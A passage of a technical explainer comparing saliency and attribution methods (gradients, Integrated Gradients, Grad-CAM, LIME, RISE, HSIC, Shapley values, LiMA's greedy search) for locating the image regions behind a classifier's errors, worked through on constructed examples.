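$$g_i = \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $f_c(x)$ is the score of class $c$ on the image $x$. One backward pass gives the derivative of $f_c(x)$ with respect to every pixel, and adding up the derivatives within a region gives that region's score. Each derivative measures how a tiny change to one pixel affects $f_c(x)$ while all the other pixels keep their actual values.

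The constructed bird photo only has scores for regions that are fully visible or fully hidden, so a gradient needs a rule for the values in between. Let each region $i$ have a visibility $m_i$ between 0 and 1, and interpolate the scores multilinearly. At a visibility of 0.5, for example, the score is halfway between its values with the region hidden and with it visible. For the true class $t$, this gives

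$$F_t(m) = 0.1(m_A + m_B) + (1-m_{D1})(1-m_{D2})(0.3\,m_A + 0.3\,m_B + 0.1\,m_A m_B)$$

The score is linear in each region's visibility, so its derivative with respect to that visibility at the full photo equals the effect of hiding that region alone. The derivative is 0.1 for the head (A), 0.1 for the wing (B) and 0 for each background patch, so the gradient misses the background, just as hiding one region at a time does.

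The map for the wrong class is completely blank, because hiding any single region leaves that class's score unchanged.

The true-class map still ranks A and B first, which is the best order for these four regions, but it can't distinguish the background patches from regions that have no effect on the model.

Real networks don't necessarily follow this interpolation. A half-darkened patch may look like a shadow or a new object, and a network can respond very differently to a tiny change in a patch than to hiding the patch. A real gradient map could therefore give D1 and D2 non-zero values, but those values might not reflect the effect of removing the background.

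### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

The blank map is an example of saturation, in which a score stops responding to small changes in an input that has a large effect on it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though $x$ accounts for the whole rise.

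Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline image $x'$ and moves in a straight line to the actual image. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies it by the total change in that pixel:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, this takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations. The resulting attributions add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's, a property called completeness. In the example with the flat function, $x$ gets the full credit of 1.

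For the constructed photo, the straight line from the empty image raises all four visibilities together, from 0 to 1. The derivative for D1 at visibility $\alpha$ is

$$-(1-\alpha)(0.6\,\alpha + 0.1\,\alpha^2)$$

This is zero at both ends and about −0.16 near the middle, where the bird is partly visible and the other patch does not yet hide D1's effect. Its average is −0.108, so Integrated Gradients gives each background patch −0.108 and each bird part 0.208, for a total of 0.2. Under this interpolation, these are also the regions' Shapley values, although the two methods can differ on other functions.

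Integrated Gradients correctly marks the background as suppressing the true class, but it gives the two patches a total of only −0.217, even though revealing both next to the fully visible bird lowers the score by 0.7. The gap grows as more patches carry the same information. With ten interchangeable patches instead of two, each would get about −0.006, for a total of −0.056, although their joint effect would still be −0.7.

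Explaining the wrong class's score avoids this dilution. The bird parts don't affect that score, so the background patches D1 and D2 receive all the attribution for its rise from 0.05 to 0.7, or 0.325 each. Ten patches would still share the same 0.65. With this target, Integrated Gradients finds the regions behind the constructed error, though real backgrounds rarely act so independently of the object.

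### The choice of baseline and path

A path that reveals the regions in a different order also satisfies completeness but can divide the total differently. These are the true-class results for three paths from the empty image to the full photo:

| Path | A and B, each | D1 and D2, each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All regions together | 0.208 | −0.108 | 0.2 |
| Bird first, then background | 0.45 | −0.35 | 0.2 |
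| Background first, then bird | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |

The background gets the full blame of −0.7 if it appears after the bird, but none if it appears first, because there is then no bird for it to suppress.

Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it always treats interchangeable inputs equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report other researchers' counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims and give four sets of conditions that do single out the method. Such conditions justify a way of dividing the score but don't guarantee that the largest share goes to the regions whose removal would correct an error.

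The baseline matters just as much. Starting from a photo of the bird with its background hidden would give D1 and D2 −0.35 each, but choosing that baseline requires already suspecting the background. With a black baseline, a completely black pixel always gets zero because the formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$. In the photo of sheep that a network mistook for a cow, the suspected cause was a black sheep, and Integrated Gradients would tend to give its darkest pixels little credit.

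Some variants change the path or the baseline to reduce these problems. Sarpong and Commey describe Guided Integrated Gradients, whose path avoids stretches where the score is flat, and Blur Integrated Gradients, whose path goes from a blurred image to a sharp one. Both still require a choice of path.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works with a network's internal feature maps instead of its pixels. In a convolutional network, each feature map records where in the image a certain pattern appears. Grad-CAM usually takes the maps from the last convolutional layer and calculates how the raw class score $z_c$ responds to each. It averages this gradient over all positions to get one weight per map, then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

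$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u} \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A_u^k}, \qquad L_u^c = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k^c A_u^k\Big)$$

Here $A_u^k$ is the value of feature map $k$ at position $u$, and $Z$ is the number of positions. The method then enlarges the result to the size of the image.

The weights come from a linear approximation of the rest of the network, so like the plain gradient they can miss the joint effect of redundant features. Averaging also gives a feature the same weight everywhere, so if it raises the score in one place and lowers it equally in another, its weight is zero and it disappears from the map. HiResCAM, a variant that Sarpong and Commey describe, avoids the averaging by applying the gradient separately at each position.

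The result also depends on which layer the map comes from. Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from shallower layers of a ResNet distinguished classes much less well. Maps from deep layers distinguish classes better but are coarse. In VGG, an older convolutional network, the last layer has 14 by 14 positions, each covering a square of 16 by 16 pixels in a standard input, so a small misleading object can blend into its surroundings. But this grid of 196 cells is finer than LiMA's default of 49 regions, so coarseness alone can't explain why LiMA gets better results.

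### Which weaknesses are worse on errors

Saturation and the choices of baseline, path and layer can distort the map for any image, even one the model classifies correctly. A low probability for the true class does not by itself worsen the plain gradient's ranking of pixels. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so a low probability shrinks every pixel's score by the same factor.

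Discarding the signs of attribution values does more harm when the prediction is wrong. Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values because these probably belong to other categories in the image. This helps to isolate the object when the prediction is right, but the evidence for another category may be what someone needs to find when it is wrong. Many plain gradient maps show absolute values, which makes a suppressing region look like a supporting one. Computing the map for the wrongly predicted class can make the misleading evidence positive, but this doesn't help if redundant regions have saturated that class's score.

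Gradients measured at the full image are also poorly suited to explaining an error. The model predicts the wrong class on that image, and correcting the prediction may require hiding several regions at once. A gradient at the full image may contain no information about the effect of such a large change. Gradients can also miss redundant evidence when the prediction is correct, but in that case the model's prediction on the full image is already the outcome that the map has to explain.

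The experiments don't show that gradient methods as a group decline more on errors than other methods do. In the LiMA paper's tests on sound clips, Integrated Gradients had lower Insertion scores than the random-masking method RISE on correct predictions from both models, but slightly higher scores on errors. RISE did better on misclassified lung images. These results suggest that misclassified inputs are difficult for both kinds of method.

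### Methods adapted to an architecture

Gradient methods can improve considerably when they take account of a model's structure. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, developed such a method for CLIP. The vision-transformer version of CLIP splits an image into patches and collects information from them in a separate "class token". Only this token enters the final comparison with the text, so the patches' own outputs in the last layer have no gradient. Zhao and colleagues instead go back to the last attention layer, which computes the token's output $o$ as a weighted sum of one vector $u_i$ per patch. The score for patch $i$ is

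$$H_i = \max\Big(0,\ \lambda_i \sum_k \frac{\partial s}{\partial o_k}\,u_{ik}\Big)$$

Here $s$ is the match between the image and the text, $k$ indexes the vector components, and $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the token's query matches the patch, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Zhao and colleagues use $\lambda_i$ because the model's actual attention weights concentrate on very few patches.

Grad-ECLIP needs only a partial backward pass and took 0.017 seconds per image, compared with 6.2 seconds for RISE. Chen and colleagues found that its Insertion score on correctly classified images was more than twice the plain gradient's and close to RISE's. Grad-ECLIP's results still depend on the layers used. In an image-retrieval test, its Insertion minus Deletion was 0.033 with the last layer alone and −0.183 with the last eight layers combined.

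Zhao and colleagues also tested it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, making one map for the true class and another for the predicted class. The two maps are identical whenever CLIP is right, so any difference in the averages comes from its errors. They measured CLIP's average accuracy while revealing or hiding up to half of the pixels:

| Map's target | Accuracy while revealing top pixels | Accuracy while hiding top pixels |
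|---|---|---|
| True class | 38.4% | 24.6% |
| Predicted class | 36.7% | 25.4% |

Lower accuracy after hiding pixels normally indicates a better attribution map. Here, however, the extra 0.8 percentage points of accuracy must come from images that CLIP had misclassified and got right once the evidence for its wrong answer was hidden. The effect is small, but it suggests that a gradient map for the wrong class sometimes contains the regions behind an error.

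Grad-ECLIP still approximates the score as linear and discards negative values. It also treats each $\lambda_i$ as fixed, even though removing a patch from the input would change how much attention the others receive.

### Gradients that include interactions

Second derivatives measure how the gradient for one input changes with another, so they can detect interactions that the plain gradient misses. In the constructed photo, the second derivative of the true-class score with respect to D1 and D2 is 0.7 at the full image, although both first derivatives are zero.

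*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) uses second derivatives to group interacting pixels. The method starts from the pixel that Integrated Gradients ranks highest within a segment of the image, adds pixels that interact strongly with it, and repeats this to build five sets. It then scores each set by averaging the set's combined gradient along a path from the baseline. To test the maps, the researchers replaced the highest-ranked pixels with estimated values and measured the loss of accuracy. On ImageNet, H-Sets scored 0.26 to 0.38 across four networks, compared with 0.06 to 0.30 for Integrated Gradients. The gain was smaller on bird photos.

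All these images were correctly classified. The method has a clear disadvantage on errors because it takes the absolute value of each set's gradient. It might correctly group D1 and D2, but it would mark them as important without showing that they suppress the true class. Second derivatives at the full image also fail when there are three interchangeable background patches. Hiding any two would leave the third in place, so the second derivative for every pair would be zero.

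*Integrated Hessians*, an earlier method, averages second derivatives along a path instead of relying on the full image alone. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) obtains the same values by applying Integrated Gradients twice, which splits each input's score into contributions from pairs. On the constructed photo, this gives D1 and D2 a joint value of +0.07, and D1 and the head −0.05. The signs match those of the interactions calculated earlier. But an image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixel positions, while 49 regions have 1,176 pairs, so this analysis is much more practical for regions.

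## Why perturbation and Shapley methods miss them too

Perturbation methods hide parts of the input and observe how the output changes. They need no access to the model's internals, and they can directly measure the effect of hiding a whole region, which a gradient only approximates. But they combine the results from many masked images into one number per region. When the model is wrong, that number can obscure the effect of a region that suppresses the true class only when certain other regions are visible.

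### Occlusion and LIME

Occlusion, the simplest of these methods, covers one part of the image at a time and records how far the target score falls. In the constructed bird photo, this gives both background patches zero importance. *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) gives a similar example with a face, where covering an eye or the mouth alone may barely change the score, but covering both may change it substantially. Petsiuk and colleagues used a window of 64 by 64 pixels when they compared occlusion with RISE. A larger window can hide neighbouring regions together, but no single window can cover regions scattered around an object without covering the object too.

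LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), hides several regions at once. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) divides the method into three steps for images:

1. A segmentation algorithm divides the image into superpixels.
2. LIME hides random sets of superpixels and runs the model on each masked image.
3. It fits a simple model that predicts the score from which superpixels are visible.

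The simple model is usually linear. Let $z_i$ be 1 if region $i$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and let $f_c(z)$ be the score of the masked image. LIME fits $g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$ by minimising

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big[f_c(z) - g(z)\big]^2 + \Omega(g)$$

The weight $\pi(z)$ is larger for masked images that are closer to the original, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated explanations. The coefficient $\phi_i$ is the importance of region $i$. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) reports that the original LIME code uses 50 superpixels and 1,000 masked images by default. The LIME paper left open how many samples are appropriate.

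On the constructed photo, LIME's scores depend on how fast $\pi$ falls as more regions are hidden. If all 16 masks have equal weight and no penalty is applied, each bird part gets 0.188 and each background patch gets −0.163. If nearly all the weight goes to the full photo and to images with one region hidden, LIME gives the same scores as occlusion, including zero for each background patch.

### RISE and HSIC attribution

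RISE draws a coarse grid of 7 by 7 cells, each on or off with equal probability. It enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image, shifts it by a random amount, and darkens the image wherever the grid is off. After $n$ such masks, the importance of pixel $i$ is

$$R_i = \frac{1}{n\,\mathbb{E}[M_i]}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f_c\big(x \odot M^{(k)}\big)\,M_i^{(k)}$$

Here $M^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th mask and $\odot$ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication with the image. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that, apart from the smoothing, this estimates the average score over all masks in which the pixel is visible.

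For the constructed photo, we can skip the smoothing and make each region visible half the time. When the head (A) is visible, the whole background is hidden in a quarter of the masks, and the wing (B) is visible in half of them. This gives

$$R_A = \frac{0.9 + 0.4}{8} + \frac{3\,(0.2 + 0.1)}{8} = 0.275$$

The wing gets the same value. When D1 is visible, the true class scores 0, 0.1, 0.1 or 0.2, depending on which bird parts are visible, so each background patch gets the average, 0.1. A region with no effect would get 0.181, the average over all masks. A value of 0.1 therefore means that the patch suppresses the true class, but on a map with only positive values it looks like weak support.

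HSIC attribution, by Novello and colleagues, also uses random masks, but it measures how strongly the score depends on each region's visibility. HSIC stands for Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion. With $n$ masks, the estimate for region $i$ is

$$\text{HSIC}_i = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\text{tr}(KHLH)$$

The matrix $K$ records whether region $i$ has the same visibility in each pair of masks, $L$ records how similar the two scores are, and $H$ subtracts the averages. With on-off masks, the result measures how much the distribution of scores differs between when the region is visible and when it is hidden. It can therefore detect effects that leave the average score unchanged, but it is never negative, so it can't distinguish regions that raise the score from regions that lower it.

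### Shapley values and Kernel SHAP

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's payoff among its members. For $N$ regions, it averages the marginal contribution of region $i$ over all the orders in which the regions could appear:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq V \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[f_c(S \cup \{i\}) - f_c(S)\big]$$

The regions of the constructed photo can be revealed in 24 orders. In 18 of them, revealing D1 changes nothing, because either D2 is already visible or no part of the bird is visible yet. D1 lowers the true-class score by 0.3 in four orders and by 0.7 in the remaining two. Its average effect is therefore −2.6/24, or about −0.108.

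Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME's regression produces exact Shapley values with the right weights. Their method, Kernel SHAP, drops the penalty and gives a masked image with the set $S$ visible the weight

$$\pi(S) = \frac{N-1}{\binom{N}{|S|}\,|S|\,(N-|S|)}$$

The fit must also exactly match the scores of the empty and full images. Its coefficients equal the Shapley values when the regression includes every possible mask, but with 49 regions Kernel SHAP can only use a sample of them.

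The methods give these results for the true class on the constructed photo. The HSIC values use all 16 masks and the settings of Novello and colleagues.

| Method | A or B | D1 or D2 | A region with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.188 | −0.163 | 0 |
| RISE | 0.275 | 0.1 | 0.181 |
| HSIC | 0.051 | 0.026 | 0 |
| Shapley | 0.208 | −0.108 | 0 |

All five methods rank the bird parts above the background, which is the best order for these four regions. Averaging shrinks or hides the suppression here without changing that order. If the photo also had a region with no effect, HSIC would wrongly rank the suppressing patches above it.

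### When averaging spoils the order

The averages rank the photo's regions correctly because each region, when it has any effect, always pushes the true-class score in the same direction. The ranking can be wrong when a region raises the score in some combinations and lowers it in others.

Suppose another misclassified image has three equal-sized regions, C, D and E. With E hidden, the true class scores 0.2 when C and D are also hidden, 0.6 with only C visible, 0.5 with only D visible and 0.1 with both visible. Showing E always adds 0.05. The full image therefore scores 0.15, and hiding only D raises the score to 0.65.

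Adding C raises the score by 0.4 if D has not been added yet and lowers it by 0.4 if D has, so C's Shapley value is 0. D's value is (0.3 − 0.5)/2 = −0.1, and E's is 0.05. E therefore ranks above C, although C alone raises the score by eight times as much. RISE gives the same order, with 0.40 for E, 0.375 for C and 0.325 for D. Occlusion and LIME with equal weights also give this order.

| Ranking | Methods | Insertion | Highest confidence, one region allowed |
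|---|---|---|---|
| C, E, D | Best possible order | 0.475 | 0.6 |
| E, C, D | Occlusion, LIME, RISE, Shapley | 0.358 | 0.25 |
| C, D, E | HSIC | 0.292 | 0.6 |

HSIC finds C because C's visibility changes the spread of the scores, though not their average. But it then ranks D second, which immediately cancels the benefit of C. Without the limit on the visible area, the first two rankings both reach 0.65, so the highest confidence reveals the mistake only when the limit is tight.

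These numbers require an interaction of −0.8 between C and D, which is stronger than any in the bird photo and may be rare in real images. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that a similar reversal can occur in Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all true or false. The paper calls a feature relevant if it appears in at least one rule that guarantees the prediction and has no unnecessary conditions. Exact Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that this happens because the average includes sets of features that should not count. In the example, half of C's average comes from adding C after D, a case that a good ranking would leave out.

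### Rare combinations and small samples

In the LiMA paper, Chen and colleagues blame sampling for inaccurate estimates and noisy maps. Averaging is a separate problem, because more samples bring an estimate closer to the true average but can't correct the ranking of C and E.

Redundancy makes the sampling problem worse. Suppose the prediction becomes correct only when ten redundant regions are all hidden. If each region is visible half the time, independently of the others, then on average one mask in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ hides all ten. Chen and colleagues used 500 masks per input for RISE and HSIC in their timed comparisons, which would give about a 39% chance of including at least one such mask. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 or 8,000 masks, depending on the network, which would include about four or eight such masks on average.

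Even a few such masks wouldn't be enough to identify the regions. If the constructed photo had ten interchangeable background patches, each would affect the score only when the other nine were hidden. Each patch's average effect on the true class would be about −0.0006. With 500 masks, the random error in estimating this effect would be about ten times as large, so the estimate would have the wrong sign almost half the time. Making the error as small as the effect would take roughly 50,000 masks.

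RISE's smooth masks can help here because they darken neighbouring pixels together. If the redundant regions are small and next to each other, RISE hides them all far more often than once in 1,024 draws. The benefit is smaller with LiMA's default of 49 regions, because each is on average as large as one cell of RISE's grid, and it disappears if the regions are far apart. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that sampling sometimes makes the maps noisy, especially when objects vary in size.

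Kernel SHAP has a different problem. With 49 regions, it gives more than half of its total weight to images that show at most five regions or at least 44. Images that show at least 44 hide at most five, so they can't hide all ten redundant regions. If Kernel SHAP draws masks in proportion to these weights, about 18% of them hide all ten. But around nine in ten of those masks show five regions or fewer, which may be too little of the object for the model to recognise.

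### Objections to Shapley values as importance

Lundberg and Lee recommend Shapley values because no other additive attribution has three properties together:

- The attributions add up to the model's output, starting from a base value.
- A missing feature gets zero.
- If a feature's contribution grows or stays the same in every context, its attribution does not fall.

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) accept the mathematics of Shapley values but argue that the values' formal properties don't make them a good measure of feature importance.

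One of their objections is that counting an exact copy of a feature as a separate feature changes the other features' Shapley values, even though the predictions stay the same. They prove this for a version of Shapley values that fills in hidden features based on the visible ones, but the choice of regions has a similar effect in the constructed photo. Merging D1 and D2 into one region puts more blame on the background, changing its total from −0.217 to −0.333, and raises each bird part's value from 0.208 to 0.267.

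Shapley values can also be uninformative for a model whose inputs interact strongly. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies independent features that each average zero. Every feature gets an equal share of the output, even if one value is much larger than the others. Chen and colleagues cite the critique for the narrower point that Shapley-based methods may give all the relevant features low values. The diluted values of redundant background patches are an example.

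Kumar and colleagues also question the averaging itself. Each marginal contribution measures a region's effect in one specific context, such as D1's effect when the bird is visible and D2 is hidden. They see no clear reason why averaging these effects should give a sensible summary, because people find some comparisons more informative than others. For someone investigating an error, the comparisons that reverse the prediction matter most, but they may make up a tiny part of the average. Kumar and colleagues also cite a user study that found no evidence that SHAP explanations helped people judge whether a prediction was correct.

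### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether attributions show how a model behaves near an input, such as whether increasing a feature would increase the output. Their main theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is the property described above for Integrated Gradients, with the baseline's score averaged if there are several baseline inputs. Linearity requires that when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP meet both requirements. RISE and HSIC are not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

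The theorem has three further conditions:

- The feature is continuous, and the question concerns values within a fixed distance of its actual value.
- The baseline has some probability of falling outside that range, within a larger interval of possible values.
- The possible models include every function that follows the behaviour in question inside the range and is continuous with two linear pieces outside it.

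Ordinary neural networks of moderate size can meet the last condition. Under these conditions, take any two behaviours that a user wants to tell apart and any test that relies only on the attributions. Let specificity be the test's lowest probability of recognising the first behaviour, over all the models that have it, and let sensitivity be the same for the second. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

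Random guessing already reaches the bound, so no such test can guarantee a better result. The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input and adjusts them elsewhere until their attributions match.

The theorem is a worst-case result over all possible models, so it does not establish that the map for a particular classifier is wrong. It is also not directly about hiding regions, because a region that is either shown or hidden is not a continuous feature, and hiding it moves the input to the baseline instead of changing it slightly. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same result for discrete inputs, but only those with more than a few possible values. Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both completeness and linearity, and the theorem limits what users can infer from their results. Sarpong and Commey are therefore inaccurate when they summarise it as showing that no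 attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

For on-off regions, a simpler argument shows that Shapley values alone can't determine how much hiding D1 and D2 would help. If a model had A and B each add 0.208 to the true-class score and D1 and D2 each subtract 0.108, whatever else was visible, its Shapley values would be identical to those of the constructed photo. But hiding both D1 and D2 would raise the score to 0.42 in this model and to 0.9 in the photo.

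Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image data sets. They changed one feature by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution indicated the direction or size of the model's response. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases, and plain gradients and LIME were also close to random guessing on images. Each image feature was a single pixel, so the image results are weak evidence about whole regions.

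### Direct tests, groups and interaction values

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark, provided that the model's output can't change too abruptly. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. In failure attribution, the equivalent test is to hide a set of regions and see whether the prediction changes, but someone still has to choose which sets to try.

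*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes attributing importance to groups of features. It proves that single-feature attributions can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that grouped attributions can represent these functions. It criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for offering no clear way forward, but they do recommend direct queries. Its result on grouped attributions is more useful for the constructed photo, where a single score for D1 and D2 together would show their combined effect, which their separate scores hide.

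Interaction values keep the regions separate but add a number for each pair. Novello and colleagues calculate this number by subtracting the two regions' individual HSIC scores from their joint score. The difference isolates the interaction only if the similarity between masks is measured in a suitable way. They derive such a measure for regions that are visible half the time.

The Shapley version averages the interaction of two regions over the possible sets of other visible regions. It gives −0.8 for C and D, which explains why C's individual value of 0 is misleading. It gives +0.333 for D1 and D2, a sign that they are redundant. But with ten interchangeable patches, the value for each pair falls to about 0.007, because two patches interact only when the other eight are hidden. Scoring all ten as a group would avoid this dilution, but 49 regions can form more than eight billion groups of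 ten.

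## How marginal-contribution scoring ranks regions, and what guarantees it has

Search methods such as LiMA measure each region's marginal contribution only given the regions already chosen, rather than averaging it over many contexts. Their greedy search takes the best immediate gain at each step without accounting for later choices.

### Scoring a set of regions

Chen and colleagues' 2024 method needs an existing attribution map to form its regions. It divides the image into a grid of patches, ranks them by their importance on that map, and groups them in that order into regions of equal size. With 100 patches and 25 regions, for example, the four highest-ranked patches form one region and the next four form another. If the map gives a suppressing patch about the same importance as a supporting one, both can end up in the same region, and no later step can separate them.

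LiMA removes this dependence by using superpixels, Segment Anything or plain patches. Segment Anything's segments can overlap, so Chen and colleagues remove each overlap from the larger segment and group any uncovered pixels into a separate region.

Both methods rate a set of regions $S$ with four scores. Let $h(S)$ be the feature vector that the network computes when only $S$ is visible, and let $q$ be a vector that represents the target class, such as CLIP's encoding of the class name. In the 2024 paper, the consistency and collaboration scores are

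$$s_{\text{cons}}(S) = \frac{h(S)\cdot q}{\|h(S)\|\,\|q\|}, \qquad s_{\text{colla}}(S) = 1 - \frac{h(V \setminus S)\cdot q}{\|h(V \setminus S)\|\,\|q\|}$$

The consistency score is high if the visible regions alone resemble the target class. The collaboration score is high if the image no longer resembles that class once those regions are hidden. Chen and colleagues added the collaboration score to account for regions that have little effect alone but are indispensable as part of a group.

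The confidence score measures how strongly the model favours a single class. LiMA calculates it from the class probabilities $p_c(S)$, where $K$ is the number of classes:

$$s_{\text{conf}}(S) = 1 + \frac{\sum_c p_c(S)\log p_c(S)}{\log K}$$

This is 1 if one class has all the probability and 0 if every class has the same share. The 2024 version requires a specially trained network that outputs an amount of evidence $e_c$ for each class, and uses $1 - K/\sum_c (e_c + 1)$.

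Finally, the effectiveness score rewards variety, so that the search does not fill up on regions with the same content. It adds up each region's cosine distance to its nearest neighbour in the set:

$$s_{\text{eff}}(S) = \sum_{i \in S}\ \min_{j \in S,\, j \neq i} \text{dist}\big(h(\{i\}), h(\{j\})\big)$$

Neither the confidence score nor the effectiveness score depends on the target class, which can be a problem when the model's prediction is wrong. A set of regions that makes the model confident in the wrong class gets a high confidence score. Effectiveness can also favour the wrong regions, because a patch of background adds more variety to a set containing a bird's head than the wing does.

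The weights determine how much this matters. The 2024 method gives all four scores a weight of 1, while LiMA's objective is

$$20\,s_{\text{cons}} + 5\,s_{\text{colla}} + 0.05\,s_{\text{conf}} + 0.01\,s_{\text{eff}}$$

With these weights, going from no confidence to full confidence adds only as much to the total score as a 0.0025 increase in consistency, so the target-independent scores can do little more than break near-ties.

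Chen and colleagues tested the scores separately on correctly classified ImageNet photos with ImageBind. Consistency alone gave an Insertion score of 0.632 and collaboration alone gave 0.560, compared with 0.746 for all four together. Dropping either confidence or effectiveness left the Insertion score above 0.743, which is unsurprising because both have tiny weights.

On misclassified photos, they compared only the two main scores:

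| Main scores used | Highest confidence, up to 25% of the image | Highest confidence, whole image allowed | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | 0.082 | 0.611 | 0.269 |
| Consistency | 0.503 | 0.639 | 0.295 |
| Both | 0.535 | 0.756 | 0.468 |

Collaboration alone is nearly useless for finding a small set of regions that recovers the true class. This makes sense because its first steps only measure the effect of hiding a few regions from an image that the model already gets wrong. But adding it to consistency raises Insertion by 59% on misclassified photos, compared with 18% on correctly classified ones.

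### The two-sided score on the constructed photo

Gu and colleagues reduce this objective to its two main parts. Let $G(S)$ be the target-class score when only $S$ is visible. Their search maximises

$$F(S) = G(S) + G(V) - G(V \setminus S)$$

The first term measures whether $S$ is enough to produce the target score, and the difference between the other two measures how much of that score disappears without $S$. If $G$ replaces the similarity to the target class, $F$ is the equally weighted sum of consistency and collaboration, up to a constant.

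With the true class as the target, greedy search ranks the constructed bird photo as follows:

| Region added | Score with the chosen regions visible | Score with the chosen regions hidden | $F$ | Change in $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | |
| A (head) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| B (wing) | 0.9 | 0 | 1.1 | +0.6 |
| D1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.7 |
| D2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

At the first step, the head and the wing tie at 0.5, while each background patch scores 0. After the head is selected, adding the wing gives 1.1 and adding a background patch gives 0.2. The first two regions recover a true-class score of 0.9, which corrects the prediction, so the remaining regions are suspected of causing the error.

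Here a region's position in the ranking is more informative than the size of its change. D2's change is zero because D1 has already caused the whole drop in the true-class score, but D2 still comes last. If the photo also had a region with no effect, greedy search would place it third, between the wing and D1. That region would then also look like a possible source of the error, so someone looking for the source should check where the true-class score falls.

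The two-sided score also helps with redundant evidence. If the target is the wrong class, its score is 0.7 when any background is visible and 0.05 otherwise. Under $G$ alone, D1 adds 0.65 and D2 then adds nothing, so D2 ties with the head and the wing. Under $F$, D2 adds another 0.65, because hiding both patches removes the wrong class's support. Both patches therefore rank ahead of the bird. This works less well for larger groups. With three interchangeable patches, the second would tie with the bird parts, since the third would still support the wrong class.

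But equal weights can also make a ranking worse. At the first step, a region's gain in $F$ is its marginal contribution to an empty image plus its marginal contribution when all the other regions are visible. In the earlier three-region image, C's two contributions, 0.4 and −0.4, cancel out. E gains 0.1 and is ranked first, which leads to the same inferior order as Shapley values. Searching on $G$ alone gives the best order (C, E, D). LiMA's weights of 20 and 5 also give this order, because C's first gain becomes $20 \times 0.4 - 5 \times 0.4 = 6$, compared with 1.25 for E.

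### LiMA's two-ended search

Plain greedy search scores every remaining region at every step. For 49 regions, this takes $49 + 48 + \dots + 1 = 1{,}225$ evaluations of the objective. LiMA saves some of them by building the ranking from both ends:

1. It scores all the unranked regions and adds the best one to the top of the ranking.
2. It takes the $n_p$ regions that scored lowest in the same round as candidates for the bottom.
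3. Of these, it places at the bottom the one that gives the lowest objective together with the regions already there.
4. It repeats these steps, and stops filling the bottom once no more than $n_p$ regions remain.

Two-ended search ranks two regions per round instead of one, so it needs fewer rounds. With the default of $n_p = 8$, the top of the ranking takes 645 evaluations and the bottom takes 160, or 805 in total. On the constructed photo with $n_p = 1$, two-ended search needs 8 evaluations instead of 10. It places one background patch at the bottom after the first round and still ranks the head and the wing first.

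Chen and colleagues report that LiMA queries the model 1,660 times and plain greedy search 2,500 times. Evaluating a set of regions takes two queries, one with the set visible and one with it hidden. These evaluations account for 1,610 of LiMA's queries and 2,450 of greedy search's. The remaining 50 in each case would match one query per region, which the effectiveness score needs, plus one for the full image.

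The saving comes at a price in quality. These are the results for ImageBind on correctly classified photos:

| Search | Insertion | Deletion | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain greedy | 0.8099 | 0.1260 | 32 s |
| Two-ended, $n_p = 1$ | 0.6445 | 0.2048 | 16 s |
| Two-ended, $n_p = 4$ | 0.7303 | 0.1309 | 18 s |
| Two-ended, $n_p = 8$ | 0.7463 | 0.1280 | 20 s |
| Two-ended, $n_p = 16$ | 0.7542 | 0.1269 | 25 s |

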